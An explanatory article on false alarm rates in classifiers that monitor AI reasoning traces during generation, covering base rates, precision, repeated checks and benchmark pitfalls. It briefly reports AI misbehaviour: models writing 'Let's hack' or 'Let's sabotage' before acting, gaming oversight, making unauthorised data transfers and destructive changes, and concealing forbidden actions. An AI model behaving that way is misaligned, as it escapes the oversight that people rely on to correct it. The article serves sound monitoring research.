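# False alarms from classifiers that monitor AI reasoning as it is generated

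## What a streaming classifier checks and what counts as a false alarm

Most advanced language models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. Some AI developers run a second program, a streaming classifier, that repeatedly scores the trace as the model writes it and can raise an alarm before it ends. An alarm may stop the model, send the request to a different model or alert a person. The alarm is false if the trace involved no real misuse or misbehaviour.

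A classifier that is accurate on a single piece of text can still raise many false alarms, because real misuse is rare, a long trace goes through many checks, and models often reason about harmful actions without taking them. Medical screening programmes, which test large and mostly healthy populations for uncommon diseases, have measured a similar problem for decades.

### How developers came to monitor reasoning

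The trace is worth reading because of how these models are designed and trained. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text. Any long enough chain of serial reasoning therefore has to go through the trace, which acts as working memory. Developers also mostly grade the final answer in training and not the trace, so the trace can contain things that training has removed from the answer, including an intent to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces before doing so.

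A history by the Stanford AI Lab traces the idea of monitoring AI reasoning to 2021, when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued that tests on fixed cases give an incomplete picture of a model, which is a reason to monitor it in use. In a 2022 blog post, Tamera Lanham proposed automated tools for scanning a deployed model's reasoning. In November 2023 Silen Naihin and colleagues built such a tool, which read the "thoughts" and actions of AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent. It caught more unsafe behaviour when it could read the thoughts. Little followed until September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length. The phrase "CoT monitoring" first appeared in a March 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues.

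The Stanford history dates the move into production to 2026, which looks a little late because AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) found a description of live monitoring in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involved tools. The traces may also be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulty in monitoring their newest models, a trend that mostly affects what monitors miss.

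### One trace, from input to action

Suppose a user asks for help securing a company's mail server, and the model reasons for 200 sentences before answering. If a classifier scores the trace so far after every sentence, and each scoring counts as one check, it makes 200 checks. Other systems check at every token (a word or piece of a word) or at every step of an agent's work.

A streaming classifier can check the text itself or the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while producing the text. A small classifier that reads activations is called a probe. Probes add very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a small separate model over the same token. This is little enough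 that a developer can run a probe at every token.

Each check produces a score, and the classifier compares it with a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set out the rule formally. With $s_t$ for the score at check $t$, higher meaning more suspicious, and $\lambda$ for the threshold, the alarm comes at

$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \ge \lambda\},$$

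the first check whose score reaches the threshold. (Their own scores measure safety, so their alarm comes when the score falls below $\lambda$.) One crossing is enough. If sentence 40 of the mail-server trace describes an attack and sentence 41 explains how to block it, the low score at 41 comes too late to matter.

What happens next varies a good deal:

- **Stop.** A developer using Anthropic's models receives a stream that ends with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.
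- **Reroute.** In the apps for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to its most recent Opus model and tells the user so. Through the main programming interface the default is a blocked request.
- **Ask a second classifier.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes probes that pause the text on its way to the user while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. If it is not, the text resumes. This is a form of staged review, a cheap test on everything followed by costlier tests on whatever it flags.
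- **Notify a person.** OpenAI's internal monitoring pages staff who can halt a job, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

A false alarm does more damage if it ends a session than if it causes a brief pause. Timing also affects whether a monitor prevents harm. OpenAI's misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying it, and the company warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

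### Misuse, misbehaviour and faulty reasoning

Misuse is when a user tries to get a model's help with something harmful. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues check for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Misbehaviour is when the model does something nobody asked for, and the user may be blameless. OpenAI's examples are transferring sensitive data without authorisation and making destructive changes the user did not request.

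Some monitors check for errors in reasoning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built one that inspects each step and interrupts at the first bad one. In their example, 48 hair clips are sold in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. A trace that takes "half as many" to mean double arrives at 144 instead of 72. Attackers can plant such errors, but often nobody intends any harm. Whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A flawless plan for making a nerve agent should trigger a misuse classifier, but it would be a false alarm if the same plan triggered a monitor for faulty logic.

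Some systems that run during generation do not read the reasoning trace. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sorts published guards by whether they classify the prompt alone, the finished answer, or the response as it is generated. Even the last kind usually reads the response rather than the trace. Cunningham and colleagues describe an exchange classifier that reads the prompt and then the response in batches of tokens. OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra scans prompts and generations. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses activations from the prompt, before any reasoning exists, and the paper leaves monitoring of the trace to future work.

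Most of the systems that explicitly cover the reasoning trace monitor for misbehaviour. OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads Astra's chain of thought together with its actions and the conversation. It covers all or part of Codex, ChatGPT and one of the company's programming interfaces, but not the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents that reads whole sessions, including chains of thought. Anthropic's internal coverage is uneven. A table in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists every extended-thinking output from common agent software as monitored, but only 5% of another class of extended-thinking output and 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic.

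Some of the best production figures on false alarms come from misuse classifiers whose published descriptions concern prompts and responses, so applying those figures to reasoning traces is an inference. It probably underestimates the false alarm rate, because a trace contains more discarded ideas than an answer does.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

Take 100 traces, 20 of them truly harmful, and a classifier that raises 24 alarms. The numbers are invented.

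| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful traces | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless traces | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful traces that the classifier flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and statisticians call it power. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless traces that the classifier flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are harmful, 16 of 24, or about 67%. Medical researchers call it positive predictive value.

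People often confuse the last two. A false alarm rate of 10% means that the classifier flags 10% of harmless traces, not that 10% of its alarms are false. In this example, a third of the alarms are false. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all traces that are truly harmful. The example sets it at 20%, but it is far lower in real traffic.

Developers often publish another measure, the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that raises an alarm (24% here). It includes both true and false alarms, and a reader cannot separate them without knowing which traces were harmful. The flag rate does show that false alarms make up at most 24% of all traffic.

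Improving one of these measures can worsen another. Anthropic acknowledged this tradeoff for Fable 5, where it prioritized its classifiers' coverage to launch sooner and left improvements in precision for later.

### False alarms per what?

A false alarm rate is meaningless without a unit. Imagine a service that handles 1,000,000 traces, 100 of them real misuse, and checks each trace 200 times. Of the 999,900 harmless traces, 1,000 trigger one false alarm each. Each conversation holds ten traces, and each user has five conversations.

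| Unit | Harmless units, roughly | Share with a false alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check | 200,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| Trace | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Conversation | 100,000 | up to 1% |
| User | 20,000 | up to 5% |

The same thousand alarms give rates that differ by a factor of 10,000. The table uses "up to" because several alarms may fall on one conversation or one user. The first row is the per-check false alarm rate, the chance that a single check of a harmless trace raises an alarm. The second is the trace-level false alarm rate, the chance that a harmless trace raises at least one alarm before it ends. Schirmer and colleagues count by whole sequence, as in the second row. Wang and colleagues do too when they report that about 98% of valid reasoning paths run without interruption, a trace-level rate of about 2%.

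Published figures are seldom this easy to compare. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system for a month in shadow mode, recording its alarms on live traffic without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. For Fable 5, Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* relays Anthropic's statement that requests fall back to an Opus model in less than 5% of sessions. This gap of up to a hundredfold doesn't show that the second system is worse, because a session can contain many queries, the Fable classifiers cover more subjects, and both numbers are flag rates, not false-alarm rates. Nobody outside the company can work out from these two figures how much of the gap comes from counting sessions instead of queries.

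It is sometimes most important to count false alarms per user. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them. It acknowledges that this is "a coarse tool" in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask similar questions. A security researcher who sends hundreds of legitimate requests a week has hundreds of chances to be wrongly flagged, even if the false alarm rate per request is low.

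### A harmful thought or a harmful outcome

To calculate any of the figures so far, someone must first label each trace harmful or harmless. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are safe to store together. The model works out in its trace that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas, then advises the user to keep them apart. This is an exploratory thought, a passage in which the model considers, quotes or rejects something harmful without acting on it. Someone labelling thoughts might mark the trace harmful, while someone labelling outcomes would not.

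Judging the same classifier by thoughts instead of outcomes changes its measured results. If five of the eight false alarms in the first table were on traces like this one, the switch would make them true alarms and raise precision from 67% to 88%. The detection rate would also change, because unflagged traces with similar passages would count as misses.

Researchers label reasoning in different ways. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instructs its grading model to predict whether the final response would be harmful and to ignore whether the chain of thought itself is. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels individual steps, using 16 categories of behaviour, some of which contribute to harm and some of which mitigate it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any trace in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" only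 when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation.

Labelling thoughts is useful for some purposes. Korbak and colleagues value the trace partly because it can reveal a model's goals before the model has done anything wrong, and a researcher studying those goals would want such passages flagged. For a system that cuts off a user's work, the outcome is the better standard, and the definition of a false alarm as an alarm without real misuse or misbehaviour is based on it. Even then, some correct alarms will concern traces that would never have led to harm, a problem known in medicine as overdiagnosis.

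Outcome labels are hard to use for training a streaming classifier, which has to score a trace before there is an outcome. Cunningham and colleagues describe two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training on whole-exchange labels would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening. The researchers changed the training so that positions the probe already rates as harmless carry almost no weight. The probe can then leave the opening unflagged in both exchanges and respond only when the harmful part begins.

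## Why most alarms are false when misuse is rare

The rarity of misuse is enough to make most alarms false, even if reviewers have settled whether each trace is harmful or harmless and the classifier makes only one decision per finished trace. Real streaming classifiers make many decisions per trace, which adds more false alarms.

### A million traces, a hundred of them misuse

In the service with 1,000,000 traces, 100 of them real misuse, a classifier with a 90% detection rate flags 90 of the 100. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless traces. About one alarm in 112 is therefore real misuse.

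Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% removes 95% of the false alarms, but about 500 remain alongside the 90 true ones, so precision is only 15%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate. Out of $N$ traces, $\pi N$ are harmful and the classifier flags $d\pi N$ of them. Another $(1-\pi)N$ are harmless, and it flags $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. Precision is the first group of alarms divided by all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

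$$\text{precision} = P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the chance that an alarm is true by the chance that it is false gives

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

The first factor is the odds of misuse before the classifier has run, here 100:999,900, or 1:9,999. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the number an alarm multiplies those odds by. With $d = 90\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the ratio is 90, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. Even after this large increase, the trace is still almost certainly harmless.

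For half of all alarms to be true, the odds after an alarm must be even, so the likelihood ratio has to equal 9,999. Solving for the false alarm rate gives

$$f = d\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.9}{9{,}999} \approx 0.009\%,$$

or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless traces. For a target precision $q$ other than one half, multiply by $(1-q)/q$. A target of 90% therefore requires a false alarm rate of 0.001%.

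Overall accuracy, the share of all traces classified correctly, is nearly useless when misuse is this rare. The classifier with a 1% false alarm rate gets about 99% of traces right, but a program that never raised an alarm would get about 99.99% right while catching no misuse.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored reasoning traces. Intrusion detection systems search a network's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If every ten records are grouped into one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are hostile.

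With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be real. If the site tolerates 100 false alarms a day, which is one per thousand events, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the site's one security officer to stop paying attention well before that point. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, and had no experiments on security staff.

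He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. This is because the false alarm rate has more room to improve. In the odds formula, doubling $d$ helps precision exactly as much as halving $f$, but a detection rate of 70% can rise by a factor of 1.4 at most, while a false alarm rate of 1% can fall by a factor of a thousand.

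Axelsson compared his requirement with three published studies of detector performance. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best performer in a large evaluation run for DARPA, the US military's research agency, although that test used simulated traffic. Axelsson cautioned that his base rate was an assumption, and that as much work remained to prove that detectors could not meet the standard as to prove that they could.

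When misuse is rare, a high probability that an unflagged trace is harmless is almost no evidence that the classifier works well. In the running example, with the 0.05% false alarm rate, only 10 of some 999,400 unflagged traces are misuse, so an unflagged trace has a 99.999% probability of being harmless. But a randomly chosen trace already had a 99.99% probability of being harmless.

### The same test in two populations

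Precision depends on both the classifier and the population it is applied to. Axelsson illustrates this with a hypothetical medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of positive results are correct. With the same test, half of the positive results are correct in a high-risk group where one person in 100 is ill, and 92% are correct in a group where one in ten is ill.

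*VX-One* (2026) reports results for a two-stage attack detector on five days of network traffic, counted in flows (exchanges between two machines). The share of flows that were part of an attack varied greatly from day to day.

| Day | Attack share of flows | Accuracy | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | 0% | 99.85% | – | – |
| Tuesday | 3.1% | 99.85% | 99.6% | 95.8% |
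| Wednesday | 36.4% | 99.79% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 99.61% | 97.8% | 55.2% |
| Friday | 41.1% | 99.74% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Accuracy barely changes, but precision falls from 99.8% on Friday to 55.2% on Thursday. On Monday, when there were no attacks, all of the roughly 800 alarms were false.

The change in the base rate caused most of the fall in precision, but the detector also did worse on Thursday's harmless traffic. The published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.14% on Friday and 0.39% on Thursday. Thursday's precision would have been around 77% with Friday's false alarm rate, while Friday's would still have been above 99% with Thursday's.

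All of these base rates are far higher than 1 in 10,000. Thursday's attacks, the rarest in the table, made up one flow in 207.

### Why balanced benchmarks hide the problem

Researchers usually test classifiers on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. This is a sensible way to measure how well a classifier separates the two, because a realistic sample of 10,000 traces might contain only one case of misuse. But the headline score is misleading as a forecast of how the classifier will perform in use.

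F1, a common score for classifiers, is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. On a balanced set, the running example's classifier scores 0.942 with a 1% false alarm rate and 0.947 with a 0.05% rate. On the million traces, the scores are 0.018 and 0.26. The twentyfold difference in false alarms decides whether anybody can work with the system, but it changes F1 on the balanced set by only 0.005.

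*StepShield* (2026) tests monitors for coding agents on 108 rogue and 108 clean records of an agent's work. The best monitor, a language model that judges each step, has an F1 of 0.95, with a detection rate of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%. The paper calculates that the monitor's precision would be 60% if 8.1% of records were rogue. At the running example's base rate, its precision would be 0.17%, or one true alarm in about 590. The 60% figure is itself uncertain because the false alarm rate is based on only six false alarms in 108 clean records. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, which gives a precision between 42% and 77% at the 8.1% rogue rate.

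A poor monitor can also get a respectable F1. Flagging every case in a balanced set gives a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F1 of 0.667. *StepShield*'s pattern-matching monitor, which searches for 847 suspicious text patterns, scored 0.65. It flagged 86% of rogue records and 78% of clean ones, so an alarm barely helped to tell them apart. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), where monitors predict from an agent's early steps whether it will go on to act unethically, two small models averaged exactly 0.667, presumably because they flagged nearly everything.

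The *PreAct-Bench* results also show that ranking monitors by F1 can be misleading. On the balanced set, Google's Gemma3-27B has an average F1 of 0.839, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has 0.815. But when the paper recalculates for a base rate of 8%, Gemma's precision is 35% and GPT-5.4's is 100%. Gemma had the higher F1 because it missed 14% of unethical cases while GPT-5.4 missed 31%, and on a balanced set that outweighed Gemma's many false alarms.

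*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, finds that a ranking of tools carries over to other base rates when it uses the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate. In the odds formula, the base rate multiplies every tool's odds by the same factor, so the tool with the highest ratio has the highest precision at any base rate. The precision itself still changes with the base rate. A flag from GPT-5.1 only doubles the odds that a citation is fake, so if 2% of citations were invented, 24 of every 25 of its flags would be false. At that base rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer fakes but has a precision of 9.3%, compared with 4.0% for GPT-5.1.

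AUC also hides the problem, because it does not depend on the base rate. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a random harmful trace scores higher than a random harmless one. With misuse at 1 in 10,000, only the part of the curve with false alarm rates around 0.01% or lower is useful, and that part contributes almost nothing to the area. Suppose that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.99. A threshold that catches 90% of misuse flags 2.2% of harmless traces, and about 0.4% of alarms are true. To make half of the alarms true, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the classifier caught only about 21% of misuse.

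Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues avoided F1 because it ignores correctly cleared cases. They instead multiplied the detection rate by the share of negative cases that a monitor clears, so a monitor that always answers "yes" scores zero. They tested monitors that read part of a reasoning trace and predicted whether the model would stop thinking within the next 100 tokens. Half of the test cases were positive, but a GPT-5.2 monitor that gave only yes-or-no answers predicted "yes" in 97% of cases, and in 100% when given a few labelled examples. The score exposes such indiscriminate monitors but still weights the two classes equally. The running example's two classifiers would score 0.891 and 0.900.

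Publishing the two error rates separately is more useful because readers can then put any base rate into the odds formula. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does this with its miss rate and false alarm rate.

Even a separately reported false alarm rate depends on which harmless cases the researchers chose. Wang and colleagues took a model that grades reasoning steps and tested it on correct reasoning from two benchmarks. Its false alarm rate was 3.63% on one and 41.09% on the other. Axelsson suspected a similar problem in the DARPA evaluation, where detectors caught a much smaller share of unfamiliar attacks but their false alarm rate did not rise. He thought the testers might have varied the attacks and left the harmless background traffic much the same.

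### Shadow mode and the rule of three

The most direct way to get representative harmless traces is to run the classifier on live traffic in shadow mode, where it flags traces without stopping them. A reviewer can then see what the model finally did. Once the classifier starts stopping traces, the reviewer has to guess how each stopped trace would have ended.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for fabricated content in a working AI agent, where shadow mode caught a fault that offline testing had missed. The offline test had produced no false alarms, but it contained only four harmless cases. On the monitor's first production run, a rule against repeated boilerplate misfired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26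 days without an alarm.

How much do 26 quiet days prove? If the true false alarm rate is $f$, the chance of no alarms in $n$ independent harmless cases is $(1-f)^n$, which is close to $e^{-fn}$ when $f$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the silence:

$$e^{-fn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad fn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

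If a monitor raises no alarms in $n$ harmless cases, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 26 harmless days without an alarm, the limit is nearly 12% of days. A monitor with a 10% chance of a false alarm each day would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in 26 days.

Under the rule, a developer needs about 6,000 harmless traces without an alarm to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%. Showing that it is below 0.009%, the level at which half of the running example's alarms would be true, takes about 33,000. GPT-5.4's perfect precision on *PreAct-Bench* therefore doesn't establish that its precision would be high when misuse is rare. Even if the benchmark contained 1,000 harmless cases and the model flagged none, its false alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%. With misuse at 1 in 10,000, precision could then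 be as low as about 2%.

A test that produces only a few false alarms can also leave precision uncertain. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard for a video generator that releases its output chunk by chunk. A probe decides which chunks a slower video model should inspect. The combined system interrupted one of 225 harmless streams, a rate of 0.4% (95% interval 0.08% to 2.47%). In the running example, precision would be about 10% at the lower end of that interval and less than 0.4% at the upper end. The researchers acknowledge that a sample of this size cannot separate two rates below 2%, so it cannot show whether their guard interrupts fewer harmless streams than running the video model on every chunk, which had a rate of 1.8%.

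All of these limits assume that cases are independent. That assumption can easily fail, as it did with the star-rating fault, where one cause set off alarms across about ten sources. Ten thousand traces from a single customer's automated workflow may contain little more information than a few dozen varied ones.

### Auditing the traces that raised no alarm

A developer can calculate both precision and the false alarm rate by reviewing the alarms. In the running example, reviewers would find that 90 of the 590 alarms are true and 500 are false. Dividing the 500 false alarms by roughly a million traces gives a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The developer doesn't know exactly how many traces are harmless, but misuse is so rare that using the total number of traces instead adds negligible error.

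The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the missed cases are among the unflagged traces. Ten of the 999,410 unflagged traces are misuse, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 on average, and auditors would find nothing about nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, finding nothing is compatible with misuse in up to 0.03% of unflagged traces, or 300 in total. The true detection rate could then be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

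Auditors can combine samples by weighting each reviewed case by the number of cases it represents. Cao and colleagues checked their automatic harm labels this way. Fifty participants judged 790 chunks of video without seeing the prompts or the automatic labels. The sample included every chunk from 70 complete streams, plus 150 chunks automatically labelled harmful and 150 labelled harmless. After weighting, the automatic labeller had a precision of 96.1% and a detection rate of 82.8%.

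The method worked there because harm was common in the test material. When misuse is rare, the weights become very large. If auditors review all 590 flagged traces and 10,000 of the unflagged ones, each unflagged trace in the sample stands for 100 others. Finding no misuse in that sample gives an estimated detection rate of 100%, and finding one case gives 47%. The audit cannot produce any estimate between those two, including the true value of 90%.

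### Flag rates, imperfect labels and estimates of the base rate

A live service can always count its flags. In symbols, the flag rate is

$$F = \pi d + (1-\pi) f.$$

How close the flag rate is to the false alarm rate depends on the classifier's precision. If a million queries produce 500 false alarms and 90 true ones, the flag rate is 0.059% and the false alarm rate is 0.05%. If they produce 10 false alarms and 90 true ones, the flag rate is 0.01%, ten times the false alarm rate of 0.001%. The more precise the classifier, the further its false alarm rate is below a published flag rate such as Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% of queries.

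It is also tempting to read a flag rate as the amount of misuse. In the running example with a 1% false alarm rate, the classifier flags 1.009% of traffic, a hundred times the true base rate. Rearranging the formula corrects for this in principle:

$$\pi = \frac{F - f}{d - f}.$$

In practice, the correction fails when misuse is rarer than false alarms. If the developer measures the false alarm rate as 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.12%, twelve times too high. If the developer measures it as 1.1%, the estimated base rate is negative.

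Human and automatic labels have the same problem, because labellers also raise false alarms. A labeller who wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless traces as misuse would produce about 1,000 false cases in the million traces, which contain only 100 real ones. Cao and colleagues had two automatic systems label the same 4,193 chunks of video. One called 38.1% of them harmful and the other 22.0%. The first system also found harm in 2.7% of streams made from plainly harmless prompts, which the researchers treat as its error rate. That rate is tolerable for comparing defences on a test set full of harmful material, but too high to measure misuse that occurs in 1 in 10,000 traces.

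The distortion can also vary by category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a classifier to sort reports of AI security incidents into categories and measured its precision, which ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst. At 13% precision, most of the reports assigned to a category don't belong there, so the raw counts could rank a rare problem above a common one. The analysis applies large corrections to such categories and reports wide uncertainty in the results.

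### Published base rates

The figures that researchers use as realistic base rates differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they count different things. *PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% from the share of malicious user requests in two collections of chatbot conversations published in 2023 and 2024, one of them compiled to study toxic language. The paper treats this figure as a proxy because it doesn't measure how often models misbehave. The 8.1% in *StepShield*, which the paper calls realistic, is the share of rogue records in a dataset that the researchers generated with a language model. It reflects how they built the dataset and should not be used to estimate live behaviour.

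At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. This is a narrow category of misbehaviour, and the figure includes only the cases Anthropic found.

None of these figures measures misuse in the reasoning traces of a public service. The running example's 0.01% is an assumption that falls between them. The choice matters a great deal, as a classifier with a 90% detection rate shows:

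| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false alarm rate | Precision at a 0.05% false alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8% (the proxy in *PreAct-Bench*) | 89% | 99% |
| 0.01% (running example) | 0.9% | 15% |
| 0.001% (upper limit in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*) | 0.09% | 1.8% |

The base rate also depends on the unit counted. *HALLMARK* cites 53 papers with invented citations among 4,841 at a major AI conference, about 1.1%. The share of individual citations that are invented must be far lower, because each paper contains many. Likewise, the share of users who attempt misuse will be higher than the share of traces that involve it, so a developer who uses the user rate to estimate the precision of a classifier that flags traces will get an inflated estimate.

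Better disclosure would help, but current proposals concentrate on misses. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five indicators about the monitoring of reasoning traces. One is the proportion of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor. The five don't include the false alarm rate or the base rate, so even if a developer published them all, outsiders still couldn't calculate what share of its alarms are true.

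## How repeated checks along a trace add up

The precision figures for the running example assumed one decision per finished trace. A streaming classifier may score each trace hundreds of times, and every check is another chance for a harmless trace's score to cross the threshold. The false-alarm rate for a whole trace can therefore be far higher than the rate for one check.

### If the checks were independent

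Let $p$ be the per-check false alarm rate and $n$ the number of checks. One check of a harmless trace stays below the threshold with probability $1-p$. If the checks are independent, so that the score at one says nothing about the score at another, all $n$ stay below it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The trace-level false alarm rate is the chance that at least one does not:

$$f = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the classifier in the running example has a per-check false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Over 200 checks, $f$ is $1 - 0.9999^{200}$, or about 2%, so about 19,800 of the 999,900 harmless traces raise a false alarm. If the classifier also catches 90 of the 100 cases of misuse, about one alarm in 221 is real.

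| Checks per trace | Trace-level false alarm rate | False alarms | Precision with 90 true alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 19,800 | 0.45% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 181,000 | 0.05% |

When $np$ is small, $f$ is very close to $np$, so ten times as many checks produce almost ten times as many false alarms. To reach a given trace-level rate $f$, a developer therefore needs a per-check rate of roughly $f/n$. For half of all alarms to be true, the trace-level rate must be 0.009%, so the classifier can raise only one false alarm in about 2.2 million checks.

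Medical researchers use the same formula. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, combined 116 studies of screening tests for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. They estimated that a woman who follows US screening guidelines has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her lifetime, if she doesn't smoke and has no pregnancies. For the lowest-risk group of men the figure is 38.9%. With several kinds of test, where test $d$ has false positive rate $p_d$ and a person takes it $T_d$ times, the formula becomes

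$$f = 1-\prod_d (1-p_d)^{T_d}.$$

A developer could use this version when several classifiers check the same trace, for example one for weapons and another for cyberattacks. As White and Algeri state, it assumes that repeats of one test are independent and that the different tests are independent of each other.

### Neighbouring checks share most of their text

After sentence 101 of a trace, the classifier scores the same 100 sentences it scored a moment earlier, plus one more. If the score was high at sentence 100, it will probably still be high at 101. Scores can also be related across a whole trace, as when a harmless trace about malware scores higher from beginning to end than one about gardening.

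This correlation does not change the expected number of crossings. The 999,900 harmless traces go through about 200 million checks, and at a per-check rate of 0.01% about 20,000 of those checks cross the threshold. What correlation changes is how many traces those crossings fall on. If every affected trace crossed at all 200 of its checks, only 100 traces would be flagged. If every affected trace crossed exactly once, 20,000 would be. The true trace-level rate must lie between these extremes:

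$$p \le f \le np.$$

The independence formula gives a figure just below the upper limit. Positive correlation usually brings the rate down from there.

To find where the rate falls, a developer can run the classifier in shadow mode and count the crossings in each flagged harmless trace. If the average is $m$, then

$$f = \frac{np}{m}.$$

Suppose the developer finds 2,000 flagged harmless traces instead of 19,800. The 20,000 crossings then average ten per flagged trace, and the trace-level rate is 0.2%. The effective number of checks is the number of independent checks that would produce the same rate:

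$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-f)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{n}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is 20. The developer cannot measure $m$ if the classifier stops each trace at the first crossing, because the later crossings never happen.

An effective number of independent checks measured at one checking frequency or threshold may not hold at another. Moving from one check per sentence to one per token might multiply the checks by 25 but increase false alarms by a much smaller factor, because consecutive tokens share nearly all their context. If scores follow a bell curve and drift gradually, crossings cluster less at a high threshold than at a low one, so an effective number measured at a low threshold would be too small for a high one.

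Correlation can also concentrate the alarms on a few kinds of work. Suppose that 1% of harmless traces concern computer security and have a per-check rate of 1%, while all other harmless traces have a rate of zero. The average per-check rate is still 0.01%. Even if the checks within each security trace are independent, the total falls from 19,800 false alarms to about 8,700, but the classifier now flags 87% of harmless security traces.

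### Repeated tests on accumulating data

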